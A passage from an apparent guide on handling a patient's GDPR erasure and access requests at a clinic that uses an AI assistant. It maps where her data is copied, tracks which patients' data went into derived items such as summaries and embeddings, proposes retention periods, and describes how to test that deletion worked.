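Suppose that after her claim is paid, Ruiz asks the clinic to delete everything the assistant has about her. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, she can require this if, for example, the clinic no longer needs the data or she withdraws her consent. Article 12 gives the clinic one month to tell her what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complex. The clinic can use the data map to find where her data is stored.

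| Copy | Who deletes it | May it stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and treatment in her medical record | Nobody yet | Yes: Spanish law requires the clinic to keep clinical records for at least five years after discharge |
| Her chat messages and the form made from them | Clinic | No |
| Case and user memory, with summaries and search indexes | Clinic | No |
| Clinic's copy of the claim form | Clinic | Only if another law requires it |
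| Calendar booking | Calendar company, on the clinic's instruction | Until the appointment is over |
| Prompts at the model provider | Provider | Not beyond the contract's period, unless flagged or required by law |
| Old traces at the logging company | Logging company, on the clinic's instruction | No |
| The claim itself | Insurer, which decides as a controller | Probably, for as long as insurance law requires |
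| Disclosure log | Clinic, at the end of its period | Yes, as evidence for possible legal claims |
| Backups | Clinic and each processor | Until they expire, if nobody uses them |

Article 19 requires the clinic to tell the insurer about the erasure, but the insurer then works out what its own duties are. If Ruiz asks, the clinic must also tell her which recipients it informed.

Under Spain's *Organic Law 3/2018*, a controller that erases data must first block it, let only courts and authorities access it until any liability has expired, and then destroy it. So the clinic removes the note about mornings from everything the agents can reach, but may have to keep a blocked copy for a while. This is a good reason not to store trivial notes.

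### Copies that a search for her name misses

The clinic can find most of the rows in the table by searching for "Ana Ruiz" or her patient reference. Some copies contain neither:

- A summary might read "patient on three-week cycle, taxi refunded after appeal".
- An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts. It contains no words, but someone with the right software may be able to reconstruct much of the original from it.
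- A rule that an agent wrote for itself might be based on one patient's case. The AEPD describes agents that refine their own instructions from past interactions.
- Another patient's trace might include Ruiz's note, as in the taxi example.

No search will reliably find these afterwards, so the clinic has to record where each item came from when the software creates it. Let *P*(*x*) be the set of patients whose data went into item *x*. If the software makes a new item from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, then

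*P*(new) = *P*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*x*ₙ)

To erase Ruiz's data, the code deletes every item whose set includes her, then rebuilds those that also drew on other people's data. An item's set grows as software combines data, unlike the set of permitted readers in information-flow control, which shrinks. If one context mixes fifty patients, everything made from it lists all fifty, which makes the records useless. Limiting each run to one patient avoids this.

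Some vector databases, which store embeddings, hide a deleted entry but don't remove it until they next rebuild their index. The clinic should check for this and schedule a rebuild.

Answering an access request depends on the same records. Under Article 15, Ruiz may ask for a copy of her data, including what is stored about her in the assistant's memory. The AEPD adds that staff may be entitled to see the prompts they typed. Searching for the person's name would give an incomplete answer for the same reasons.

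### Retention rules that make this feasible

The clinic cannot answer such requests by hand every week, so most copies should expire before anyone asks. These retention periods are suggestions, and the clinic would have to justify them in its own records.

| Data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | Delete when the request closes, at the latest after 7 days |
| Case memory | Delete when the insurer settles the claim, at the latest after 90 days |
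| User memory | Delete after a year without use, or when the patient presses delete |
| Prompts at the provider | Zero retention, stateless calls only |
| Traces at the logging company | No patient data; 30 days |
| Disclosure log | Three years |
| Backups | 30 days |

Under these rules, a request that arrives four months after Ruiz's last claim covers only her preferences, the disclosure log, her medical record and whatever the insurer holds.

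The 30-day periods leave the clinic little time to act. If it deletes Ruiz's data on the first day, the last backup containing the data expires around day 30, just within the one-month deadline. If it takes two weeks, that backup expires after the deadline, and the clinic has to tell Ruiz in its reply when the remaining copies will be deleted. Some services add their own delay. OpenAI, for example, removes objects made with its older Assistants API 30 days after the customer deletes them. Restoring a backup can also bring back erased data, so the clinic should keep a short list of erased patient references and apply it after every restore.

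The clinic can test this with its invented patient. It runs the usual request, lets the assistant save a preference for mornings, submits an erasure request and searches every system on the map for the eight values. Then it opens a new session as the same patient and asks for an appointment without naming a time. If the assistant keeps offering mornings, a copy of the preference has probably survived.
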